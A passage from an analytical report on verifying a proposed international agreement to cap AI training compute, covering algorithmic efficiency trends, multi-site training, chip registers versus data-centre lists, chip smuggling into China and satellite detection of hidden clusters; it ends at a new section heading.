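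Newer estimates vary widely. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate of about sixfold a year, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range from threefold to sixtyfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the price of running models to reach a fixed score on a test of difficult science questions fell 3.2-fold a year after adjusting for better hardware, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

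*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the size of the training run. Ho and colleagues' figures imply a 22,000-fold efficiency gain over ten years, but the 2025 paper could account for only about 3,400-fold at large scale. For tiny runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain may have been only 20-fold. The next table applies each estimate to the 16-chip limit.

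| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation | Limit after three years | Time until the limit reaches one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin*, tiny runs | 1.3-fold | 6.5 H100s | 9 years |
| *On the Origin*, large runs | 2.3-fold | 1.4 | 3.4 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7-fold | 0.8 | 2.8 years |
| Estimate cited in *From AGI to ASI* | 6-fold | 0.07 | 19 months |
| Top of Barnett's range | 60-fold | 0.00007 | 8 months |

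The slow rate of algorithmic progress for tiny runs offers little reassurance. A single H100 at half speed finishes 10¹⁶ FLOP in about 20 seconds, and the runs covered by the MIRI draft are at least a million times larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) agrees that progress so far has favoured large training runs, but suggests that a long-term shortage of computing could lead to algorithms that make better use of small runs. An agreement that caps training would create such a shortage.

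Hardware is also getting cheaper. Measuring clusters in H100-equivalents adjusts for faster chips but not for lower prices, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that computation per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with threefold algorithmic progress a year, this cuts the cost of a given capability about 59-fold in three years. Hardware able to match today's $500,000 cluster would then cost about $8,400.

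### Why the largest owners may stay ahead

Better algorithms also let the owners of large clusters train still more capable models. Scher and Thiergart call this the performance effect. They conclude that if a policy concerns only the most capable models at a given time, it may be enough to monitor whoever has the most computing power.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computation used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, if everyone has access to the same methods, a hidden cluster that stays the same size falls behind the largest runs by another factor of about five each year. The limit in a reporting rule aimed at leading developers could therefore rise over time and still cover them.

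The argument is much weaker for an agreement that stops the largest training runs from growing. When MIRI published its draft, the largest runs were about 500 times the size of the draft's cap. If those runs stopped growing and methods still improved threefold a year, a run at the cap would match them in capability after 5.7 years. At sixfold a year, it would take 3.5 years.

Whether this matters depends on what the parties fear. A state worried about losing a military lead cares how its rival's models compare with its own. A state worried that a model could help someone build a biological weapon has less reason to take comfort in the existence of better models, though those might help with defence. The MIRI draft mainly addresses dangers that do not depend on how models compare, so its limits would have to fall as the computation needed to build a dangerous model falls.

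### Training one model at several sites

In ordinary training, chips must combine their results before every new step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take about 5,000 years over home internet connections that upload 60 megabits a second.

Google DeepMind researchers published a method called DiLoCo in 2023 that makes these exchanges much rarer. Each site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it for many steps on its own data. The sites then share the changes to their parameters, average them, update the common model and start again. If they exchange results every 100 steps, they send about a hundredth as much data. The researchers trained for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance.

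Performance suffers because the copies diverge between exchanges, and averaging them produces a slightly worse model than keeping them synchronized throughout training. The drop in performance grows with the number of copies. Epoch AI reports that going from one copy to eight has the same effect as cutting training computation by a factor of 1.5. A simple extrapolation to 10,000 copies gives a factor of six.

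Developers can reduce the traffic further by sending numbers with fewer digits, sending only the largest changes, or sending one part of the model at a time while the chips keep working.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two uses of these methods. Large companies can link their own distant data centres, and volunteers can pool machines over the internet. The largest published internet run that reports its efficiency in detail is Covenant-72B, which *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) compares with an earlier run, INTELLECT-1. For company networks, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a Google run across four regions of the United States.

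| Run | Model | Sites | Links | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion parameters | Up to 14 groups of eight H100s | Internet | Chips computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 groups, mostly of eight B200s | Internet, at most 500 megabits a second down and 110 up | Chips computing 94.5% of the time |
| Google's run (2026) | 12 billion | Four US regions | 2–5 gigabits a second | Over 20 times faster than conventional methods |

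These percentages measure waiting time and leave out any loss in model quality. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 per cent for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much data. It did worse than LLaMA-2-70B on some other tests. LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023, so Covenant-72B was well behind the best models of 2026. In separate Google experiments, models trained with the new method averaged 64.1 per cent on a set of tests, against 64.4 per cent with conventional training.

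Companies may have gone further on their private networks. Aigazine reports that NVIDIA showed that a model with 340 billion parameters can be trained across data centres 1,000 kilometres apart with little loss of performance. Scher and Thiergart note that Google had already trained its first Gemini models across several data centres.

By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens took

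6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

This is about half the MIRI draft's cap and 48 times the level at which the draft requires monitoring. Eight B200s equal about 18 H100s, so each group was slightly above the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalent chips. Researchers have already shown that, for a cap this low, groups of chips near the limit can together do a large part of a forbidden run.

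Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest conventional runs. Internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, but Epoch AI did not expect them to catch up with the frontier this decade, mainly because their organisers would struggle to gather enough chips. A government that already owns the chips doesn't have this problem.

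Linked training also makes older hardware more useful. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a run that combined two generations of Google's chips. The slower groups were 18 per cent behind the faster ones, and the researchers then added a further 10 per cent variation in speed. The model performed about as well as one from a run in which every group waited for the slowest. An agreement that exempted older chips for being slower than new ones would therefore leave out hardware that can join a large run.

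### Twenty sites in place of one

Scher and Thiergart consider a state that wants to train on 100,000 H100s but divides them among 20 data centres with 5,000 each. A rule covering only sites with 10,000 chips or more would miss all 20. They suggest that a government intent on breaking an agreement could easily afford the split even if it raised the cost of the run by 30 per cent. With that increase, a run planned for 90 days would take 117 days, or the state could put 6,500 chips at each site and finish on time.

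A lower site limit still makes such a run more expensive, because training with more copies of the model loses more efficiency. The next table extends Epoch AI's figure for eight copies to other numbers of sites, showing how many chips would be needed to do the same work in the same time as 100,000 chips at one site.

| Sites | Computation needed, compared with one site | Chips per site | Total chips |
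|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 8 | 1.5 times | 18,750 | 150,000 |
| 20 | 1.8 times | 9,000 | 180,000 |
| 100 | 2.5 times | 2,500 | 250,000 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 times | 390 | 390,000 |

The larger rows are guesses because nobody has published a run with hundreds of copies at this scale. Better methods could also reduce the loss. If the pattern holds, with a limit of about 400 chips per site, a violator would need nearly four times as many chips as a single-site run needs. Inspectors would be more likely to notice that many missing chips, even if they found none of the sites.

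Companies have commercial reasons to link sites too, so linked training is not evidence of cheating. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, so that developers would not need to find that much power in one place. Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

### What treaty drafters can do

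| Response | Advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the limit | Covers smaller clusters directly | Puts hospitals, universities and eventually gamers under inspection |
| Add up chips by owner | Covers one company's 20 sites of 5,000 | Misses runs shared by many owners |
| Add up chips by network | Covers shared runs, whoever owns the chips | Requires records of what linked machines are doing |
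| Revise the limit on a schedule | Follows measured progress | Creates uncertainty for owners and repeated disputes between states |
| Restrict research | Slows the trends themselves | Holds back useful work and is hard to verify |

Lowering the limit is the simplest response to better algorithms, but it can't work for long. If the limit is cut to a third each year, a limit of 16 H100s falls to a single H100 in two and a half years, and after that it starts to include gaming computers. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspecting consumer hardware would threaten privacy and inspecting military data centres would create security risks. Barnett thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

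Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters before reducing their size further. In the DiLoCo method, every site holds a full copy of the model, so a memory limit also restricts how large a model linked sites can train. The MIRI draft's 1,280 gigabytes allows about 80 billion parameters, and Covenant-72B is close to that. A memory limit would be less effective if developers learned to split one large model between distant sites. Epoch AI describes a company, Pluralis Research, that has split an 8-billion-parameter model this way.

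Adding up chips across sites deals with splitting more directly. Scher and Thiergart note that earlier work called splitting a run "structured training", by analogy with finance. American banks must report large cash transactions and add together one customer's transactions on the same day, so several small deposits count as one large one. An agreement could similarly count all the chips that a company owns or controls. The company already knows the total, so following the rule takes little effort.

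The drawback of an ownership rule is that people often use chips they don't own. At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B over the course of the training run, and inspecting any single owner's chips would not have shown the size of the run. A cloud company may own a million chips that thousands of unrelated customers rent. An ownership rule would treat those chips as one cluster, even if no customer used more than a few hundred. It would also cover a university with one server in each of three departments. Drafters could reduce these problems by counting chips under common control, including rented ones, but cloud providers would then have to identify their customers and share that information across borders.

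Counting chips by network avoids the question of who owns them, but link speed is becoming a poor guide to which chips are training a model together. The download links of all 20 groups in Covenant-72B had a combined speed of at most 10 gigabits a second, well below the MIRI draft's threshold of 25. Google's run used 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which Douillard says existing connections between data centres can usually provide. A threshold low enough to cover these runs would also cover many ordinary offices.

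The draft's other test, whether chips are working on the same job, would cover both runs, but to apply it inspectors would need good records from operators or help from internet providers. Barnett mentions asking providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, but concedes that a competent adversary might defeat this. Such monitoring would also include the traffic of people who have nothing to do with AI.

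Scher and Thiergart propose physically limiting the links between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal connections and a very slow connection to the outside, which would be fast enough to send text to users but too slow for conventional training across groups. Drafters could then leave such groups out of the count. The proposal depends on training having to send far more data over that connection than text does, and that gap is narrowing. The groups that trained Covenant-72B exchanged results every 30 steps and compressed them at least 146-fold, so they sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had exchanged uncompressed results at every step.

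A technical body could revise the limits regularly. Scher and colleagues allow the thresholds in their draft to change after it takes effect, in addition to the 30-day emergency powers. To keep a limit within a factor of two of its intended level, the body would need to revise it every seven or eight months if algorithms improve threefold a year, and every four or five months if they improve sixfold.

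Few treaties can change their limits as fast as algorithms improve. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is one of the more flexible. Its parties review the controls at least every four years and can tighten limits on chemicals already covered without ratifying a new treaty. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it falls 81-fold in four years.

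An agreement could avoid repeated negotiations by lowering the limit automatically each year unless the parties vote to stop it. A state that benefited from a high limit could not then keep it by blocking a decision. But negotiators would have to choose the rate in advance, and algorithmic progress is uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to one change, the move from an older type of network to the transformer. A steady schedule would be too strict in quiet years and too loose after a breakthrough, when emergency powers would be most useful.

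The technical body would also need evidence, which it could get by training small test models with the latest methods and measuring how much computation they need to reach a fixed score. These tests would give more timely figures than studies of past models, but they would also produce the kind of knowledge that the MIRI draft's research ban is meant to contain, so the body would have to keep the results secret.

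Of these responses, only restricting research could slow the trends. If a ban cut algorithmic progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, a 16-chip limit would take nearly seven years to fall to one H100, instead of two and a half. Barnett expects that governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Timing matters because nobody can withdraw a method once it is widely known. Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse and advances in linked training as difficult.

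A ban would also stop useful work. Google designed its linked-training method partly to cope with broken chips. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, the method kept 88 per cent of the computing time productive, compared with 58 per cent for a conventional system that can also keep running after failures. More efficient training also lowers costs for hospitals and universities, whose research would be hard to exempt from a ban.

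Verification is also difficult. Barnett points out that few people can advance the frontier of AI research, so a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. Inspectors could interview researchers regularly, but some might move to countries outside the agreement, and governments may refuse access to classified programmes.

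## Listing buildings or tracking chips

Inspectors can apply a size limit only to hardware they know about, so an agreement also needs an inventory. States could declare every data centre above some power level, or they could keep a register that tracks each AI chip from the factory until its destruction. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart advised tracking mainly chips, and MIRI's *Summary* of their paper repeated the advice in 2026. Some of the figures behind this advice are now out of date, and chip smuggling into China has shown how a register can fail.

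### What each inventory requires

| | Building list | Chip register |
|---|---|---|
| What an entry contains | Address, owner, power and cooling capacity | Type of chip, serial number, location, connections to other chips |
| Where the data come from | Building permits, grid connections, energy reports | Factory and sales records, owners' declarations |
| What inspectors do | Check the capacity and see what is in the halls | Count chips and test a sample |
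| When it needs updating | When someone builds, extends or rewires a site | Whenever a chip is sold, moved or scrapped |
| Main weakness | Small sites, and many entries with no AI chips | Chips sold before the register began |

The MIRI draft contains the most detailed plan for a register. Each state has 120 days to file, must update its entries every 90 days and must give 14 days' notice of transfers. It reports what chips it has, where they are and how they are connected. The notice rule applies even to moves within a state's borders, and inspectors may watch them. Broken chips count as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction, and owners may not salvage parts from them without permission. Without these rules, an owner could report working chips as scrap and keep them.

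Recording the destruction of every chip would be a lot of work. A country that owned a million AI chips and replaced them every five years would retire about 550 a day.

In return, inspectors get a sum they can check:

expected stock = last count + deliveries − exports − certified destructions.

Suppose a country had 400,000 chips at the last count and has since received 60,000, exported 10,000 and destroyed 5,000. It should now have 445,000. If inspectors find 443,800, then 1,200 are missing. If those are H100s, they could reach the draft's training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 20 days.

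Instead of checking 100,000 chips one by one, inspectors can test a random sample, which works well if many are missing. If an owner has replaced 1,000 of the chips with fakes, inspectors who test 300 have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fake. For the same chance, they would need to test about 1,150 if the owner has replaced 260, and about 17,000 if the owner has replaced 16. The draft's limit of 16 chips is therefore an impractical target for sampling at large sites.

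Inspectors also have to test the chips properly. In March 2026 the US authorities arrested a co-founder of Super Micro, a company that builds servers, and accused him and two colleagues of diverting NVIDIA-equipped servers to China. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, they allegedly forged documents and used dummy equipment to pass audits. An inspector who only read the labels on the cases might have been fooled. Running a calculation on the sampled chips would be slower than reading labels but much harder to fake.

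### The case for tracking chips

Scher and Thiergart's first worry about listing buildings is that small sites are hard to find. A cluster of 5,000 H100s uses only about 6 MW, as much electricity as 5,500 American homes, and they thought a government that already had the chips could probably hide it. One training run can use several sites at once, so a state could divide a large project among clusters of this size.

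Newer chips strengthen the argument. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry in its directory of AI sites, estimates that a Google data centre in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of power for its computers. That is 1.2 kW for each H100-equivalent, the same as Scher and Thiergart's estimate. By the third quarter of 2028, Epoch AI expects the site to have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW, or 0.44 kW each. At that rate, a cluster with the computing power of 5,000 H100s would need only 2.2 MW.

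A building list with a fixed power limit would therefore miss larger clusters every year. The next table shows how much computing power could fit just below various limits. The data centre counts are 2023 estimates by the researchers Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, used in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce an AI agreement.

| Power limit | Data centres worldwide above the limit | H100s that fit below it | H100-equivalents below it at Omaha's 2028 rate |
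|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 335–1,325 | 8,300 | 23,000 |
| 0.5 MW | No estimate | 420 | 1,100 |
| 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 | 80 | 230 |

A low limit leaves less room for cheating but puts thousands more buildings on the list. Scher and Thiergart objected that most of them would hold no AI chips. This objection has weakened as AI's share of data-centre electricity has grown to about a third. But large sites use much of that electricity, and most of the 10,000 to 30,000 sites above 0.1 MW probably still contain few or no AI chips, though nobody has counted. An inspector could also cause a diplomatic quarrel by asking to enter a classified government site that turns out to be irrelevant.

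Their remaining argument is that watching the factories should be easier than searching a country for the chips, because fewer than 20 factories made AI chips when they wrote. This is still true of new chips, although China's expansion of its own production complicates it. Watching factories does not help locate the millions of chips that have already left them.

### The case for listing buildings

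A list of buildings would need far fewer updates than a list of chips, because a new data centre takes two to three years to build, while a chip can change hands in an afternoon. Construction is also easy to see. Epoch AI spots land clearing and new buildings even in low-resolution images from the Sentinel-2 satellites.

Inspectors can also find unregistered chips by looking for the buildings that house them. A smuggled or secretly made chip uses as much electricity and gives off as much heat as one bought openly, so this search works even if the supply records are wrong.

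Some governments already collect the data. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires annual reports from the owners and operators of data centres whose installed computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kW. The reports include the site's location, floor area, installed power and energy use. Five hundred kilowatts can power about 400 H100s, so the reports cover sites much smaller than satellites can reliably identify, although the threshold is still about 25 times the MIRI draft's.

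The EU wrote this rule to save energy, and it would need changes before inspectors could rely on it. Operators do not have to report how many AI chips they have. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt, and those are the sites a rival state would most want to know about. Even so, the EU's list would give inspectors the names and addresses of the companies they needed to question.

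Scher and Thiergart accept that focusing on data centres may be enough when the inspected party isn't trying very hard to cheat, as in most domestic regulation. They doubt it would work against a determined government, which would not need to build anything new. They cite an estimate that about 500 existing data centres exceed 10 MW, and note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to supply tens of megawatts or more. A navy could run a sizeable cluster without the cluster appearing in any electricity company's records.

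### Factories, packaging and memory

A chip register has to start with manufacturing. A factory prints circuits on a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into individual pieces called dies. A packaging plant mounts each die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and other plants test the finished chips and assemble them into servers. The MIRI draft requires monitoring at all of these stages and at the plants that make the memory.

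If inspectors watched only the first factory, its operator could hide working dies by reporting them as defective. Suppose the factory makes 100,000 dies and reports that 60 per cent work, when the true figure is 65 per cent. Its records would then list 5,000 working dies as scrap. Inspectors could reduce the risk by supervising the scrap, and they could also track the memory supply. An H100 has five working stacks of memory, so anyone who wanted to finish those 5,000 dies in secret would need 25,000 stacks.

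Few companies are involved. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all the dies for the most advanced AI chips and dominates the method used to package them. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think building a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years. They expect it to become easier if much simpler chips are ever enough to violate an agreement.

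A hidden production line inside a known factory seems a more immediate risk. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, estimated that China's main chip maker, SMIC, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It added that Huawei was building its own factories. A standard wafer has room for about 60 dies the size of an H100's. If half of them worked, an unreported line handling 1,000 wafers a month, a sixtieth of SMIC's estimated capacity for 2026, would produce 30,000 working dies a month. These would be slower than H100s. They would also still need memory and packaging, so the later checkpoints are worth having.

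Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, inspectors could watch the gates of certain missile plants for thirteen years, and weigh or sometimes X-ray any departing vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile. AI chips are harder to police this way because a carton of them fits in the boot of a car, so inspectors would have to work inside the plant, near the trade secrets of every company whose chips it makes. Scher and colleagues expect little disruption to other products, since an AI chip is easy to tell from a phone chip by its large memory and its circuits for matrix multiplication. They may be right about disruption, but this doesn't address the risk to trade secrets.

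Under the draft, plants that inspectors can't monitor must stop making AI chips until monitoring is possible. The draft also lets the United States and China limit how many chips the world makes each year, so that no state can build up a large stock and then withdraw. Members can normally sell chips to each other, but selling chipmaking machines requires the unanimous consent of the agreement's executive council, because a factory can go on producing for many years. If Anyone Builds It, a website that carries a similar treaty text, describes a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring or preventing smuggling proves impossible. Inspectors would still have to visit factories to confirm that they made only other products, and the world would lose the use of the banned chips.

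### Chips already sold

Even perfect monitoring of factories would miss the chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. Another 1.1 million are in China, and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect further work to identify most of these owners, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. That is thousands of times the 260 H100s that could exceed the MIRI draft's cap within 90 days. Knowing a chip's owner also doesn't establish where it is, because a large cloud company may have the chip in any of dozens of buildings.

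If sales kept growing, a register of new chips would soon cover most of the world's computing power. Epoch AI reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. After one year at that rate, a register that excluded all earlier chips would cover 60 per cent of the computing power ever sold, and after two years it would cover 84 per cent. However, a cheat would need only a small fraction of the older, unregistered chips. Those chips would become less useful as they wore out, probably over several years.

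New chips also arrive in such numbers that small counting errors matter. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. If inspectors undercounted those shipments by 1 per cent, they would miss 20,000 H100-equivalents.

The MIRI draft's appendix gives a slower timeline than the draft's 120-day deadline. Monitoring is projected to begin on the first day for clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, by day 10 for those above 1,000, and by day 100 for those above 100. Finding the remaining clusters, those between 16 and 100, would take about two years. To persuade small owners to come forward, governments could buy their chips or offer them cheap electricity in a monitored data centre. They could also buy broken chips so that nobody repairs them in secret.

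### What smuggling reveals

American export controls have, in effect, tested whether a government can track chips after they leave the factory. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is equal to about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. Chips with that much computing power could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under an hour if they all worked on a single job.

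The estimate begins with court cases and news reports, which describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Nearly nine-tenths of these come from two cases. The Super Micro case involved about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The other case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA processors. When NVIDIA catalogued the company's equipment, it found about 86,000. A register is supposed to work the same way, by comparing imports with a physical count. Here the comparison revealed a gap of about 50,000 chips but not where they were, and nobody has proved that they went to China.

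Epoch AI then had to guess how much smuggling goes unnoticed. In its central case, it assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. A 10 per cent detection rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80 per cent rate. As a cross-check, Epoch AI estimated sales by dealers inside China and got a central figure of about 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the diversion cases. Both methods rely heavily on journalism, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were independent.

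Other investigators have found traces in different records:

- CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable.
- Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compared customs figures. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.
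- C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026. It found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips, hidden inside larger contracts. Trade data revealed 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million, which had passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

Smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden from the government of the country where they end up. Selling them is legal in China, so if China joined an agreement, its government could order owners to declare them. The owners might hesitate, because American prosecutors could use a serial number to trace the supplier. An agreement would probably need some form of amnesty for chips exported in violation of earlier rules, which the US government might find hard to accept.

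The incentive to smuggle has also changed. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, estimates that the January 2026 rule on H200 sales could permit exports of up to a million chips to China. Buyers who can get chips legally have less reason to pay a smuggler, but an international agreement that restricted supply would restore that incentive.

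### Locating chips remotely

Governments have mostly tried to stop chip smuggling by watching shipments. In March 2025, the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every delivery of NVIDIA chips to ensure that servers did not "suddenly move to another ship" (Fortune, 2025). *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that American policymakers increasingly see checking a chip's location after delivery as a good way to detect smuggling.

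One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. A server sends the message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most about 3,000 kilometres. The chip is therefore within about 1,500 kilometres and can't be in Hong Kong, which is some 2,500 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may be busy.

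The method depends on the key staying inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, for example by putting another machine near the server to answer in the chip's place. Existing chips aren't protected well enough against a well-equipped state. The method is also too coarse to show which building a chip is in, so it would be more useful for detecting exports than secret domestic clusters.

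Congress has been considering such a requirement in the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would make exporters use a security mechanism that could reveal whether someone had diverted a chip. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA's engineers may disagree. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) recounts an interview in which Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, said company representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

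The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, would accept "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as an alternative to signals from the chip. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, sensibly objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move things before they arrive, so the visits should be random or at very short notice. Negotiators were considering the bill as part of the annual defence act, whose final text was due in December 2026.

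### Finding undeclared sites

If some chips are missing from the register, inspectors have to look for the buildings that hold them. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations in satellite images. Its staff told 404 Media, a technology news site, that cooling is a particularly useful clue. They count the cooling units and the fans on each one, estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and infer the site's power and, from that, its computing capacity.

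The last of these steps is the least reliable unless analysts know which chips a site contains. The Omaha site's 237 MW supports 199,000 H100-equivalents with its current mix of chips, but would support about 540,000 with the mix that Epoch AI expects in 2028.

Measured detection rates are scarce. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres in satellite images. It found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are thin evidence, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. But the pattern fits what they found about cooling equipment and electricity use:

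| H100-equivalents | Outward appearance | In satellite images | In electricity records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Around 100 MW, with a substation and extensive cooling | Hard to hide | Similar to a large industrial plant |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW, often with cooling towers beside a fairly small building | Mostly detectable if nobody disguises it | One of 335–1,325 data centres, plus factories and cryptocurrency mines |
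| 1,000 | About 1 MW, with chillers like a hospital's or hotel's | Hard to distinguish | One of somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | Nothing distinctive | Lost among millions of commercial customers |

A 10,000-chip cluster fits in about 2,000 square metres, but its cooling towers reveal it because they look out of place on a building that small. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A cluster of 1,000 chips can use smaller chillers like those on the roofs of many businesses.

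Concealment makes verification harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can fully rule out a disguised site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger would be difficult to hide. Cryptocurrency mines would make good cover because they also run many machines day and night. The US government has identified 137 of them, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would use less than a sixth of an average mine's power capacity. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting other heavy users of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, to check that nobody has turned them into data centres.

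Paper records can reveal much smaller numbers of chips. The 56 chips that C4ADS found in university contracts would fit in one or two racks and be invisible from space. MIRI's appendix rates supply-chain records as "very useful" to international inspectors for clusters as small as 16 H100-equivalents, but gives power monitoring no value below 10,000. These ratings are MIRI's untested judgement.

The same appendix rates whistleblowers as very useful at every size. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If 50 people know about a secret site and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. If only three people know, it is 6 per cent. Small clusters, which satellites are not useful for finding, also need few staff, so whistleblowers are less likely to expose them.

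However, dividing a project among many sites gives inspectors more chances to find one, and a single discovery could be enough to expose the project. Suppose a state spreads 100,000 chips over 20 hidden sites, and inspectors have only a 10 per cent chance of finding each site. If the chances are independent, inspectors will find at least one site 88 per cent of the time. In practice, a state might disguise all 20 in the same way, so inspectors would tend to find several or none.

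Inspectors may not need to be nearly certain to catch cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online essay on verification, assumes that a state inside an agreement wants to keep any cheating secret. Even a moderate chance of exposure may deter such a state if the consequences are serious. A state that expects its rivals to do nothing in response would be harder to deter.

### Why the main proposals use both

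Wasil and colleagues argue for combining several imperfect methods so that they cover each other's weaknesses. A list of buildings and a register of chips are well suited to this because they fail for different reasons. Forged sales papers can corrupt the chip register, but they do not change how much electricity a building uses. If a well-disguised building escapes a satellite search, its chips may still be missing from the supplier's accounts.

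Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend monitoring data centre construction as well as tracking chips from production, though they expect chip tracking to be more reliable. The MIRI draft combines the two approaches. Its register lists chips by location, and sites that hold covered clusters must be declared and open to inspectors. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any of these sites within 12 hours from an international airport. It also forbids states from spreading their chips over more sites than inspectors can monitor.

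Nuclear inspectors already work this way. As *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* explains, states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors check both the accounts and the layout of the facilities. Some agreements also require states to declare certain non-nuclear sites, such as buildings next to a nuclear plant.

A register of new chips also makes it easier to search for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors need to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began. Without the register, a hidden site could keep growing, and inspectors would have to keep searching indefinitely.

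Inspectors can also use the inventories to find specific problems. If a site has 15,000 registered H100s, they should account for about 18 MW. If the site is using 30 MW, the other 12 MW may be going to ordinary servers or to 10,000 unregistered chips, and inspectors can visit to find out which. If 6,000 H100s disappear between a factory and their destination, inspectors can start by checking buildings with about 7 MW of spare power capacity.

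## Mixed-use sites and sites declared free of AI work

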